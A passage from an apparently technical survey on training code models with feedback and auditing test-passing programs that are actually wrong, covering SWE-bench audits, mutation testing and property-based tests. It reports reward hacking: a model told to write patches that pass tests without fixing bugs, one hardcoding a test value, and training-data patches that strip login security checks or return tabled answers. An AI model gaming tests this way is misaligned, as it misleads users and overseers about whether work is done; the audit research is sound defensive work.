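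On CodeContests, a benchmark of contest problems, this raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 27.5% to 40.1%. Gehring and colleagues also tried filtered imitation, fine-tuning the model on its own conversations that ended in a correct program, but it scored 27.2%. Before training, the models often repeated the same program even when the feedback showed an error, which may be why imitating their successes helped so little.

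Gehring and colleagues ran a control much like ILF-Code's shuffled feedback. When they gave the trained models test results from an unrelated problem, the models repaired far fewer programs. But training the models to use feedback didn't reliably improve their performance without it. With three independent attempts and no feedback, the 70-billion-parameter model improved from 26.2% to 30.3%, while the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 11.8% to 9.7%.

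Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, address this problem directly. They call their setting RLTF, but it is unrelated to the Tencent system of the same name. Like ILF-Code, it uses feedback during training and none afterward. The model writes a first attempt, receives a critique and revises its answer. Training then makes a good revision more probable in response to the original task alone. The advantage of revision i is

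$$A_i = R(y_1^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(y_0^j)$$

where R is the reward, y₀ is a first attempt, y₁ is a revision and N is the number of attempts. The second term is the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose all eight first attempts at a task fail, and the critiques are so good that all eight revisions pass. Standard GRPO would compare the revisions with one another, find no difference and learn nothing. Here each revision gets an advantage of 1 - 0 = +1. If two of the first attempts had passed, a passing revision would get +0.75 and a failing one -0.25.

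Replacing the advantage with the plain reward gives the ILF approach. Song and colleagues found that this version did worse, because the model learns nothing from failed revisions.

They also tried weighting each revision to correct for the model having seen a critique when it wrote the revision. Small differences in probability multiply over a long answer, so these weights varied wildly, and training went better without them. Chen and colleagues had dropped similar weights from ILF-Code on the doubtful assumption that they were nearly constant, but dropping them may still have been a good choice.

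Song and colleagues tested their methods on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, using critiques from a judge model. The methods beat standard GRPO on all three, but the experiments don't include code generation.

For code, the best evidence comes from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Their method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), doesn't need a revised program at all. The model writes a program and gets feedback. A copy of the model then rereads the same program with the feedback in its prompt, and computes how probable each token now seems. The advantage of a token is

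$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where x is the task, f is the feedback and y₍<t₎ is the program up to that point. Take the faulty three-line function, whose second line starts with `lst` and continues with `.sort`. Suppose the model originally gave `.sort` a probability of 0.8. After reading that [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7] should give 18, it might see that a filter has to come first and lower this to 0.2. The advantage is then log(0.2/0.8), or about -1.4. The method also scores likely tokens that the model didn't choose, so the `=` that would begin the missing line gets a positive advantage. GRPO would instead give every token in the program the same penalty.

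The feedback consists of error messages and failed tests, plus a passing program if the model has written one for the same task. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. In one of their comparisons, which closely resembles ILF-Code with automatic feedback, the model sees the feedback, writes new programs, and is then fine-tuned on those that pass.

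| Training method | LiveCodeBench | Average on four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuning on passing programs written with feedback | 42.7% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 42.4% |

The ILF-like method did about as well as GRPO on the contest problems, and SDPO beat both while losing less of the model's other abilities. However, the model appears to have trained on the same problems it was scored on, using half of each problem's tests. The comparison between methods is still fair, but the scores don't measure how well the model would do on new problems.

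In a shorter run, error messages and test results alone brought the model to 39.9%, passing programs alone to 42.6%, and both together to 48.3%. Adding the failed program to the prompt lowered the last figure to 44.5%, because the copy then stuck too closely to the original attempt. ILF-Code always shows the refinement model the failed program. That made sense when annotators had picked programs that were nearly right, but it may hurt when the whole approach is wrong.

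SDPO depends on how well the model can use the feedback. It helped the smallest Qwen3 models only slightly, and an older model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with it than with GRPO. CodeGen-Mono, which could repair only 2% of its programs even with human help, would probably have been a poor teacher for itself.

### Whether human feedback still wins

The most recent study of model-made feedback uses tests instead of comments. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) splits the repair of software projects between two agents. The test agent reads the bug report and writes a test for the behavior it asks for. If the test fails on the old code, the system freezes the test so that the repair agent can't change it. The repair agent then writes a fix and gets up to five chances to revise it when the test fails. When one agent does both jobs, it can build the same misunderstanding into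 the fix and the test, so the wrong fix passes.

Both agents are based on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Tao and colleagues measured how many SWE-bench Verified tasks the repair agent solved with tests from different sources.

| Source of the tests | Original repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Original Qwen model | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
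| GPT-5.6 | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's reference tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The repair agent did worse with bad feedback than with none. Only 22.2% of the original Qwen model's tests failed on the old code and passed with the reference fix, so the agent often revised its work to meet a wrong requirement. Training raised the 22.2% to 62.2%, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6.

The test agent first learned to imitate a stronger model, then trained with GRPO. It received a reward only if its test rejected the old code and accepted the reference fix, and a larger one if the test also distinguished other correct fixes from incorrect ones. The repair agent received 1.5 for a correct first fix and 1.0 for a correct revision, which discouraged it from waiting for feedback. The trained pair's solve rate was 11.4 points higher than that of the original repair agent without tests, but 7.1 of those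 points came from training the repair agent, before it saw any tests.

The reference tests, which people wrote, gave about four points more than GPT-5.6's tests. This isn't a fair comparison between people and models, because the benchmark also uses the reference tests to grade the final fix. LETI, LeDex, RLEF, SDPO and the experiments of Song and colleagues replaced the annotators, but they don't compare their feedback with human comments either.

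The 2023 result therefore shows that human feedback, with repairs based on it, was better than what one 2022 model could produce. It is weak evidence about current models. Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow, and it has probably closed on tasks like those in MBPP, since models can now easily find a missing condition in a three-line function.

People may still have an advantage when the task description leaves out part of what they want. GPT-5.6's own tests raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%, about half the gain from the reference tests. On SWE-bench Pro, where a task typically has more required behaviors to test, the model's own tests raised the rate only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the reference tests raised it to 73.4%.

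## Finding wrong programs that the tests accept

All the training methods described so far treat a passing program as correct. Checking whether it really is correct means looking at behavior that the tests leave out, and even the three-lowest-numbers task has some. This program passes all four of the assertions from earlier:

```
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
    return sum([x for x in lst if x > 0][:3])
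```

The function always returns the right sum, but Python's `sort` method reorders the caller's list instead of making a sorted copy. Suppose a weather program passes in a week of daily rainfall readings, [12, 0, 3, 8, 5, 0, 9]. It gets the correct answer, 3 + 5 + 8 = 16, but its list is now [0, 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12], and the order no longer shows which day each reading came from.

Assertions about the return value can't reveal this fault, however many lists the builder tries. A test has to look at the list afterward:

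```
rain = [12, 0, 3, 8, 5, 0, 9]
sum_three_smallest_nums(rain)
assert rain == [12, 0, 3, 8, 5, 0, 9]
```

The failed program that Chen and colleagues printed in the ILF paper has the same fault, and the annotator's feedback doesn't mention it. The repair removes the fault by chance, because its new line filters the positive numbers into a separate list and the sorting step then rearranges only that list. If the refinement model had put the filter after the sorting step, the repair would have kept the fault and still passed the tests, and the original model would have trained on it.

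Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Coverage doesn't help here because all four assertions run the faulty line. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note more generally that a test can run a changed line without checking the behavior it affects (*Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies).

### What share of passing programs is wrong

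Let p be the share of a model's programs that are correct, τ the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and f the false-positive rate. The share of passing programs that are wrong is then

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones, and the model writes 1,000 programs:

| Correct programs | Wrong programs that pass | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
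|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 of 500 | 9% |
| 200 | 80 of 800 | 29% |
| 20 | 98 of 980 | 83% |

Every row uses the same tests, and only the difficulty of the tasks for the model changes. Sampling more programs doesn't help. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that if a system picks at random among the passing programs, its chance of picking a correct one levels off at one minus the share of passing programs that are wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made a similar argument and warned that training sets built by filtering would contain the same wrong programs.

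ILF-Code is a risky case because it uses only tasks that the model failed 30 times. Its refinement model had a pass rate of 19%. If the MBPP tests accepted a tenth of its wrong repairs, 10% of all its repairs would be correct and 9% would be wrong but still pass, so nearly half of the passing repairs would be wrong. The tenth is only an assumption, and the real rate may be much lower on such simple tasks, but we can't work it out from the pass rate alone.

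The false-positive rate also depends on the model. Iyengar measured it for 17 models on HumanEval, the 164 tasks from the Codex paper, and used the larger test suites of HumanEval+ to identify wrong programs. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes probably tend to affect only unusual inputs, which small test suites leave out.

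This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that passing programs from weaker models are more often wrong, because a strong model writes few wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 88%. With Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 4% of the strong model's. The model changes throughout training, so a trainer can't measure the false-positive rate once and rely on it for the whole run.

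### How an audit works

An audit looks for wrong programs among those that passed. It has four steps:

1. Collect passing programs. They can come from a leaderboard, from training data, or from a model told to cheat.
2. Run each program and the reference solution on fresh inputs, and note where they differ.
3. Decide which differences are faults.
4. For each fault, write a test that the reference solution passes and the faulty program fails.

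The repaired four-line function can serve as the reference for the small task. In step 2, the list [0.5, 1, 2, 3] exposes the earlier program that keeps only numbers of at least 1. The comparison also has to include the state of the input list, or it will miss the program that rearranges that list.

Step 3 is needed because some differences in behavior don't matter. Suppose a list of numbers also contains the text "7". The reference crashes when it compares the text with zero, while another program skips the entry. Neither behavior is wrong, because the description specifies a list of numbers.

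Random differences between runs can mislead an audit too. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each generated test 20 times on both the reference patch and the agent's patch. They kept a test only if it passed every time on one patch and failed at least once on the other.

### An attack on 49 tasks

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem. The tasks were the first 50 in SWE-bench Verified, minus one whose reference patch failed in the test setup. For each task, the model saw the bug report, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and could write up to three patches.

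Of the 127 patches that Rajan ran, 25 passed, covering 14 tasks. On three of these tasks, the only passing patches were identical to the reference fix apart from trivial differences. For each of the other 11, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with the reference patch's. All 11 had a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference, which is 22.4% of the 49 tasks. Counting every task with a passing patch would have given 28.6%.

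One of these patches, for the web framework Django, was supposed to handle binary data from a database. It returned `b'memoryview'` for any such input because that was the value in the test.

Rajan then repeated the attack three times with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three more times without showing it the reference patch. The bug report describes only some of the inputs on which patches differ, so Rajan also counted those cases separately.

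| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch with different behavior | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same each time, so these rates depend on the attacker as much as on the tests. The second column also includes patches that may be correct, because they differ only on an input the bug report never mentions. When Rajan read the first attacker's patches and counted only clear cheats, the rate was 16.3%. The tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Django and the astronomy library Astropy, so other projects could have quite different rates.

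When the attacker was not given the reference patch, 31% of its passing patches reproduced the reference fix, compared with 4% when it was given the patch to avoid. The model may have memorized the published fixes, but fixing a bug is also often the simplest way to pass the tests when the bug needs only a one-line change.

An attack shows what the tests allow, which may be more than ordinary models exploit. Rajan found that 134 public submissions to the benchmark had a solve rate 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks Sonnet 5.5 could cheat on than on other tasks of similar difficulty. The gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for all tasks where Sonnet 5.5 could pass the tests by any means, including an honest fix. Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect tasks that are easier to pass rather than inflated scores.

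### Wrong fixes in training data

For training, it matters more how many wrong programs end up in the data. Rajan checked the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. The data consists of 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent's attempts) released with SWE-smith, a collection of tasks built by inserting bugs into open-source projects. Each trajectory was kept because its patch passed the tests, so this is filtered imitation.

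Rajan could extract a patch from 3,973 trajectories. Only 280 of these patches matched the reference fix. From the others, Rajan took one per task in 12 projects and obtained a usable comparison for 873:

- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input
- 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the bug report describes
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, in the judgment of a model that reviewed those 169

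The reviewer marked 91 of the 169 differences as harmless, such as a different order or format, 18 as unclear, and the other 60 as wrong fixes. A second model, which didn't see the first one's verdicts, marked 56 of those 60 as wrong, along with 32 others. The share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models have to agree and 10.5% if one is enough. No person labeled any of these cases. The share in the full dataset is probably a little lower, since the sample left out patches identical to the reference.

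Some of the wrong fixes have serious faults. One patch removed the security checks from a login service. Another checked for the random numbers that the tests would produce and returned the answers from a prepared table. Both count as examples of good work in the training data.

Two other datasets had lower rates. In trajectories from R2E-Gym, whose tasks come from real changes to projects, 26 of 485 patches (5.4%) were wrong fixes by the first reviewer's count. In Open-SWE-Traces, released by NVIDIA, the figure was 9 of 384 (2.3%). Two of those nine came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work that the developer had included in the same pull request, so a patch could pass without addressing the reported bug at all.

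### Why a difference isn't always a fault

The drop from 60.7% to 6.9% shows how much step 3 matters. A reference patch contains many choices that nobody asked for, such as the wording of an error message, so a patch that makes different choices can be just as good. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did.

Wang and colleagues took the patches from three agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and used a tool called PatchDiff to look for new tests on which each patch behaves differently from the reference. It found such tests for 29.6% of the patches. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide on the other 51.

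One undecided case involves Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Saving a chart to a file crashed because one of its parts, the canvas, can't be saved. The agent's patch leaves the canvas out and sets it to an empty value when the chart is loaded. The reference patch keeps the canvas available after loading. The bug report doesn't specify which behavior the developers want, and a person with full access to the project couldn't determine it.

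Wang and colleagues estimate from their sample that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. This estimate counts undecided patches as correct, so the true figure could be much higher. Some faults were easy to find, since on average 7.8% of the passing patches failed tests that the projects already had. The benchmark didn't run those tests because it runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the fix.

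Wrong programs pass less often when the tests were designed to catch them, as in programming contests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 repairs of contest programs that passed the tests but differed from the reference. A further check rejected only four (1.85%).

Comparing with a reference can also miss faults that the reference shares. If the reference solution to the small task rearranged the caller's list too, the audit wouldn't flag a program that did the same.

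### TestJack and a large disagreement

A second way to handle step 3 is to start from the task description. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, have a model break the description into separate requirements, look for ones that a passing patch may violate, and write a test for each suspicion. A test counts against the patch only if it meets three conditions:

- it checks something the description requires
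- the reference solution passes it
- the patch fails it

The reference confirms that each test's expected result is right, but doesn't determine what the test should check. A second model then reviews each test against the description alone and rejects those that check behavior the description doesn't require.

In one example, the task was to make the music server Navidrome keep track of the image files for each album. The description required a new database column to store them. The agent's patch added code that uses the column but never created it, so the feature couldn't work. The patch passed because the benchmark's only graded test checks whether a folder scan finds the file `cover.jpg`, which doesn't need the database.

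Requirements that the description only implies are harder to judge. If a description doesn't state a requirement and most of the models skip it, Yao and colleagues blame the description and don't count the patch as wrong. One task, for example, asks for a flag that shows whether a text window is following its newest line. For an empty window with automatic scrolling turned off, all 30 attempts set the flag to true and the reference sets it to false, but the description supports both readings. The rule is sensible but can excuse real faults, since models may also skip a clear requirement because training never rewarded them for meeting it.

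The audit covered 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five benchmarks and rejected 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The audit rejected 7.6% of passing attempts on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro, and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 new tasks with handwritten tests meant to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks.

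Rajan also audited passing patches on DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) as wrong, while TestJack rejected 43.5%. Rajan found that 542 of the patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to TestJack's figure. Two models then screened the 542 and agreed that 47 were wrong. A stricter review of those 47 confirmed 12 as wrong, found 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. The two audits also used different models and versions of the benchmark, and Rajan left out tasks that already had a fix, but these differences probably don't explain most of the gap.

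The audits therefore seem to differ mainly in what they count as a fault. Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound, and it's hard to believe that nearly all of the 542 differences on stated requirements are acceptable. TestJack's figure could be too high, since the final judgment of what the description requires comes from a model. Having people label a few hundred of the disputed patches would help settle the question.

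Estimates for SWE-bench Verified are closer together. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the highest in *SWE-ABS*. They strengthened the benchmark's tests, which then rejected a fifth of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. Yao and colleagues argue that the strengthened tests take their expected results from the reference patch and so can penalize choices that the description leaves open.

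| Audit | Passing programs | Share judged wrong | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | three agents on SWE-bench Verified | about 11% | people, on a sample |
| Yu and colleagues | 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified | 19.8% | strengthened tests |
| Yao and colleagues | 805 attempts on SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | a new test and a model's review |
| Yao and colleagues | 2,848 attempts on DeepSWE | 43.5% | a new test and a model's review |
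| Rajan | 1,344 patches on DeepSWE | 0.9% | a difference in behavior and three model reviews |
| Rajan | 873 training patches from SWE-smith | 6.9% | a difference in behavior and one model review |

Model reviewers seem reasonably good at finding wrong programs that pass the tests, though little human checking is available. Zhang and colleagues report that in the SWE-Gym audit, two people each examined 15 passing patches that models had labeled wrong. One agreed with the models on 10 and the other on 12.

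### Writing the missing tests

Finding a wrong patch is useful for training only if the tests then change to reject it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests for tasks from the first attack, and ran each test on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the reference patch failed 65 (61.9%), so those tests would have rejected a correct fix. The failures Rajan examined came from ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

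Another model, the judge, predicted whether each new test would block the wrong patch it was written for, and Rajan checked the predictions by running the tests. The judge predicted a block in 61 cases where running the test could show whether it was right, and it was right in 31. In 14 of the other cases the test also failed on the reference patch, and in 16 it passed on both patches and so blocked nothing. When Rajan first discarded the tests that failed on the reference, the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases (38%).

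The errors add up over a whole task, because a task counts as repaired only if its tests block every wrong patch found for it. In the first run, the judge reported that seven of eight tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

Rajan's own software also failed in two ways without an error message. It read the wrong patches from a file that a later run had overwritten, so in three of the four repair runs, nearly all the new tests targeted the wrong text. A second script applied whatever parts of a patch fit, skipped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Rajan found both faults only by running the results to check them.

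The repairs worked much better with these checks in place. A later, larger pass brought the number of wrong fixes found in SWE-smith's data to 324. For 290 of them, Rajan obtained a test that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails. Comparing the first 873 patches with their references cost only about $46 in model fees.

A test written for one wrong patch can catch others. On the eight DeepSWE tasks where Rajan had confirmed wrong patches, the new tests rejected 31 of the 437 passing patches from all the models on the leaderboard. Twelve were the patches already confirmed as wrong, and nobody had reviewed the other 19. Yao and colleagues tried the same idea on a larger scale to save money. They audited up to three attempts per task in full and ran the resulting tests on all the others. This cut the cost by 85% and found 72% of the attempts that the full audit had rejected. But the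 full audit had rejected only about half of the attempts that this method rejected.

Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to vague descriptions. A new test that enforces one reading of a vague sentence rejects every patch that follows the other reading, as happened with the 30 attempts at the scrolling task. To guard against this in SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues keep a new test only if it passes with the reference patch and every other patch they haven't labeled wrong.

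## Covering more behaviour with stronger tests, properties and proofs

An audit catches wrong programs after they have passed. To catch them earlier, a builder can check more of each program's behaviour before training starts. The options range from testing a few hundred extra inputs per task to writing a proof that covers every input, and the effort rises roughly in that order. All of them depend on something the builder has to trust, such as a reference solution or a written specification, and a mistake in it leads to wrong verdicts.

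### More inputs and one reference solution

The easiest improvement is to run the program and the reference solution on many new inputs and compare the results. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes EvalPlus, the tool behind HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which works this way. EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT with a task's reference solution and a few existing inputs to generate more difficult ones. About 30 of these become seeds, which a program then varies by data type, for example by adding 1 to a number or subtracting 1 from it, or by removing, repeating or replacing an item in a list. Each new input joins the pool and can be varied again, until there are about 1,000 inputs per task. The reference solution's output counts as the right answer for each input.

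On the three-lowest-numbers task, subtracting 1 from the first item of [1, 5, 6, 7] gives [0, 5, 6, 7]. The reference returns 18 and a program that keeps zeros returns 11, so this input reveals the fault even if nobody thought to test zero. Repeating the 4 in [4, 1, 9] exposes the program that drops repeated numbers.

Removing items eventually produces a list like [5, 3], for which the task defines no answer. Liu and colleagues deal with such inputs by writing a contract, an assertion about the input:

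```
assert sum(x > 0 for x in lst) >= 3
```

EvalPlus discards any list that fails the contract. The contract can also go into the prompt to specify what the generated code may assume about its input. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts for 83 of the 164 HumanEval tasks.

When the average number of tests per HumanEval task rose from 9.6 to 764.1, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Two open models beat ChatGPT on the new tests but not on the original ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports 3.1 tests per task in MBPP and 105.4 in MBPP+.

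The main weakness is the reference solution. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of the solutions in HumanEval. One, which checks whether a date is valid, lacks a pair of brackets and so rejects the 31st of every month. If they hadn't rewritten it, a correct program would have failed on the generated input 12-31-1999.

The code that compares outputs can be faulty too. Stroebl and colleagues found 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, mostly because the comparison function crashed on very large numbers. The EvalPlus project cut MBPP+ from 399 tasks to 378 by removing those whose original MBPP tests were wrong.

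A larger suite also doesn't necessarily include the smaller one. On 313 of the 378 tasks, the extra tests share no inputs with the original tests. Stroebl and colleagues found 29 tasks where some programs passed the extra tests but failed the original ones, so it makes sense to run both.

### Tests aimed at wrong programs

Random changes to an input may never produce the one case that exposes a subtle bug. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, start from wrong programs instead and write tests to defeat them:

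1. A language model writes programs with subtle faults for a contest problem.
2. The existing tests run on these programs. Those that pass some tests and fail others stay in the pool, one for each pattern of passes and failures.
3. The model sees the faulty programs and writes tests that the reference solution should pass and at least one of them should fail.
4. A small program called a validator rejects inputs that break the problem's rules, and the reference solution supplies the expected outputs.
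5. An algorithm groups the tests by which faulty programs they catch and picks some from each group, so that the final 40 or so don't all catch the same bug.

The second step discards any program that passes all the existing tests, on the assumption that the program is correct. If the suite for the small task had only the published example, the faulty three-line function would pass and be discarded. New tests therefore never directly target faulty programs that pass the existing suite, though tests written against similar faults may still catch them.

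Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on these tests with an all-or-nothing reward. The model scored 67.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.4% when trained on the CodeContests+ tests they had started from.

They also tried a softer reward, because some of the generated tests are wrong. A program gets 1.1 for passing every test, -0.1 for passing none, and otherwise 0.1 times the fraction it passes. Suppose two of eight samples are correct and the other six pass half of the 40 tests, but one test is invalid and rejects every correct program. An all-or-nothing reward gives all eight samples 0, so the model learns nothing. The softer reward gives the correct programs 0.0975 each and the others 0.05 each. Standard GRPO then gives the correct programs an advantage of +1.73, the same as with a perfect suite. The softer reward raised the LiveCodeBench score to 68.4%. As with other partial credit,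 though, a wrong program can also get a positive advantage when no sample passes every test.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) built difficult tests for 26,600 contest problems. The share of accepted programs that were correct was 11.2 percentage points higher with these tests than with existing ones.

However, *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that model-generated tests miss bugs in human-written programs much more often than bugs in model-written ones. This bias matters less for training, where the programs being tested are written by a model. But a model asked to plant bugs may not make the same mistakes as a different model trying to solve the task.

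### Planting bugs to grade a suite

Mutation testing measures how good a suite is. A tool makes many copies of the reference solution, each with one small change, such as > replaced by >=. Each copy is a mutant, and the suite kills it if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Here are six mutants of the correct four-line function, which keeps the numbers with `x > 0`, sorts them and returns `sum(lst[:3])`:

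| Change | Published example alone | First of the four assertions to fail |
|---|---|---|
| `x >= 0` | misses it | [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7] |
| `x != 0` | misses it | [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7] |
| `x > 1` | misses it | [4, 4, 1, 9] |
| `lst[:2]` | catches it | published example |
| `lst[:4]` | catches it | published example |
| no sorting | catches it | published example |

The published example runs every line of the function, so its coverage is 100%, but its mutation score is only 50%.

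All four assertions together score 100%, which means only that they catch the bugs the tool planted. They still accept the program that keeps only numbers of at least 1 (`x >= 1`), which differs from the reference in two places, and the program that rearranges the caller's list.

In an experiment with EvalPlus, Liu and colleagues shrank the HumanEval+ suites in several ways and measured how many of GPT-4's wrong programs the remaining tests still caught. GPT-4's pass rate was 76.2% with the full suites, 86.0% with about 11 tests per task chosen to preserve coverage, 82.9% with about as many chosen to kill the same mutants, and 78.7% with about 14 chosen to catch other models' wrong programs. Mutants are a better guide than coverage for choosing tests, and models' own wrong programs are better still. A builder who has a pool of such programs should probably use it before planting bugs.

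### Models trained to write tests

The mutation score can also serve as a reward. In *Ockhamareto*, Huang and colleagues train a model to write a whole test suite at once for a given function. The reward is 0.2 times the share of tests that the reference passes plus 0.8 times the mutation score, with a bonus for suites that no other suite in the group beats on both score and size. Their 4-billion-parameter model killed 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests, while the strongest earlier method killed 31.3% with 4.7.

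They also looked for the point at which more tests add little. Across 100 functions the median was three tests, but the number ranged from one to fourteen and had no clear relation to the function's length or complexity. A fixed number of tests per task, as in MBPP, will therefore be too few for some functions.

Rewarding coverage takes fewer resources, but easy cases already cover most of a program. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *CVeDRL* that a plain coverage reward led their small test-writing model to undertest boundary cases. They replaced it with a reward that rises steeply as coverage approaches 100%.

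Both of these methods need a correct program for every training task. CURE, from *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), uses a few trusted tests instead. One model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each task, and the programs that pass the trusted tests count as correct. If a generated test accepts all the correct programs, its reward is the number of wrong programs it rejects. If it rejects any correct program, it loses a point for every wrong program it accepts.

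If two of eight programs are correct, a test that accepts both and rejects four of the wrong ones gets a reward of 4. A test that accepts all eight gets 0. A test that expects 4 for [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7] rejects both correct programs, and gets -2 if it accepts two copies of the faulty three-line function. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler reward of 1 for any test that the correct programs pass. This produced more permissive tests, with wrong programs passing a correct test 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

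For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of generated MBPP tests that were right rose from 35.8% to 79.4%. That is a large gain, but if errors are independent, a suite of 16 such tests is entirely right only about 2.5% of the time. Requiring a program to pass them all would reject nearly every correct program. Wang and colleagues instead rank programs by how many tests they pass. Let p be the share of tests that are right, a the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong test. With enough tests, a correct program will outrank a wrong one if

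$$p(1-a) > (1-p)\,b$$

With p = 0.8 and the measured error rates, a = 0.365 and b = 0.091, the left side is 0.51 and the right side is 0.02. The margin is wide, but the proof assumes that errors in the tests are independent. This assumption fails when a model overlooks the word "positive", because it will then write both the faulty function and a whole set of tests that the function passes.

### Properties that need no known answer

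Every test so far compares an output with an expected answer. A property-based test instead checks a statement that should hold for all valid inputs, and tries it on many generated ones. Two such statements for the small task are that reordering the list doesn't change the answer, and that adding a negative number doesn't either:

```
def check(lst):
    answer = sum_three_smallest_nums(list(lst))
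    shuffled = random.sample(lst, len(lst))
    assert sum_three_smallest_nums(shuffled) == answer
    assert sum_three_smallest_nums(lst + [-1]) == answer
```

The call `list(lst)` passes in a copy, in case the function rearranges its input.

For the list [5, 6, 7], the faulty three-line function returns 18, which is correct. With -1 added to the list, it returns -1 + 5 + 6 = 10. The two results differ, so the second property fails and exposes the original bug, even though the test doesn't include the correct answer, 18. The first property doesn't catch this bug, because the function sorts the list, but it does catch a program that adds up the first three entries unsorted.

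The generated inputs matter as much as the property. On [-5, -4, -3, 8] the faulty function returns -12 with or without the extra -1, so a generator that produced mostly negative numbers would rarely find the bug. Many wrong programs also satisfy both properties, including one that keeps zeros and one that returns 8 for every list. Properties work best alongside a few tests with known answers.

Choosing good properties used to be a job for people. Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could write correct tests for only 21% of the properties stated in software documentation (*Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*). Models have improved since. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) applied two model-based test generators to ten large programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports (*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at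 Writing Property-Based Tests*). Of these, 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed after the models' training data ended. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the others and fixed 23. The method worked less well where little of a program's behavior is visible from outside.

A model can also get a property wrong. The system in *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) derives properties from the task description and checks them against the public tests before using them. This catches only the errors that the public tests expose. Suppose a model proposes that the answer never exceeds the sum of the list. This property agrees with the published example and holds for any list of positive numbers. But [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7] sums to 17 and the right answer is 18, so the property would reject every correct program.

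### Proofs and what they leave open

Formal verification covers all inputs at once. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, a programmer writes a specification that lists conditions on the input after `requires` and conditions on the result after `ensures`. The checker tries to prove that every allowed input leads to an allowed result. It usually needs hints, such as a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats.

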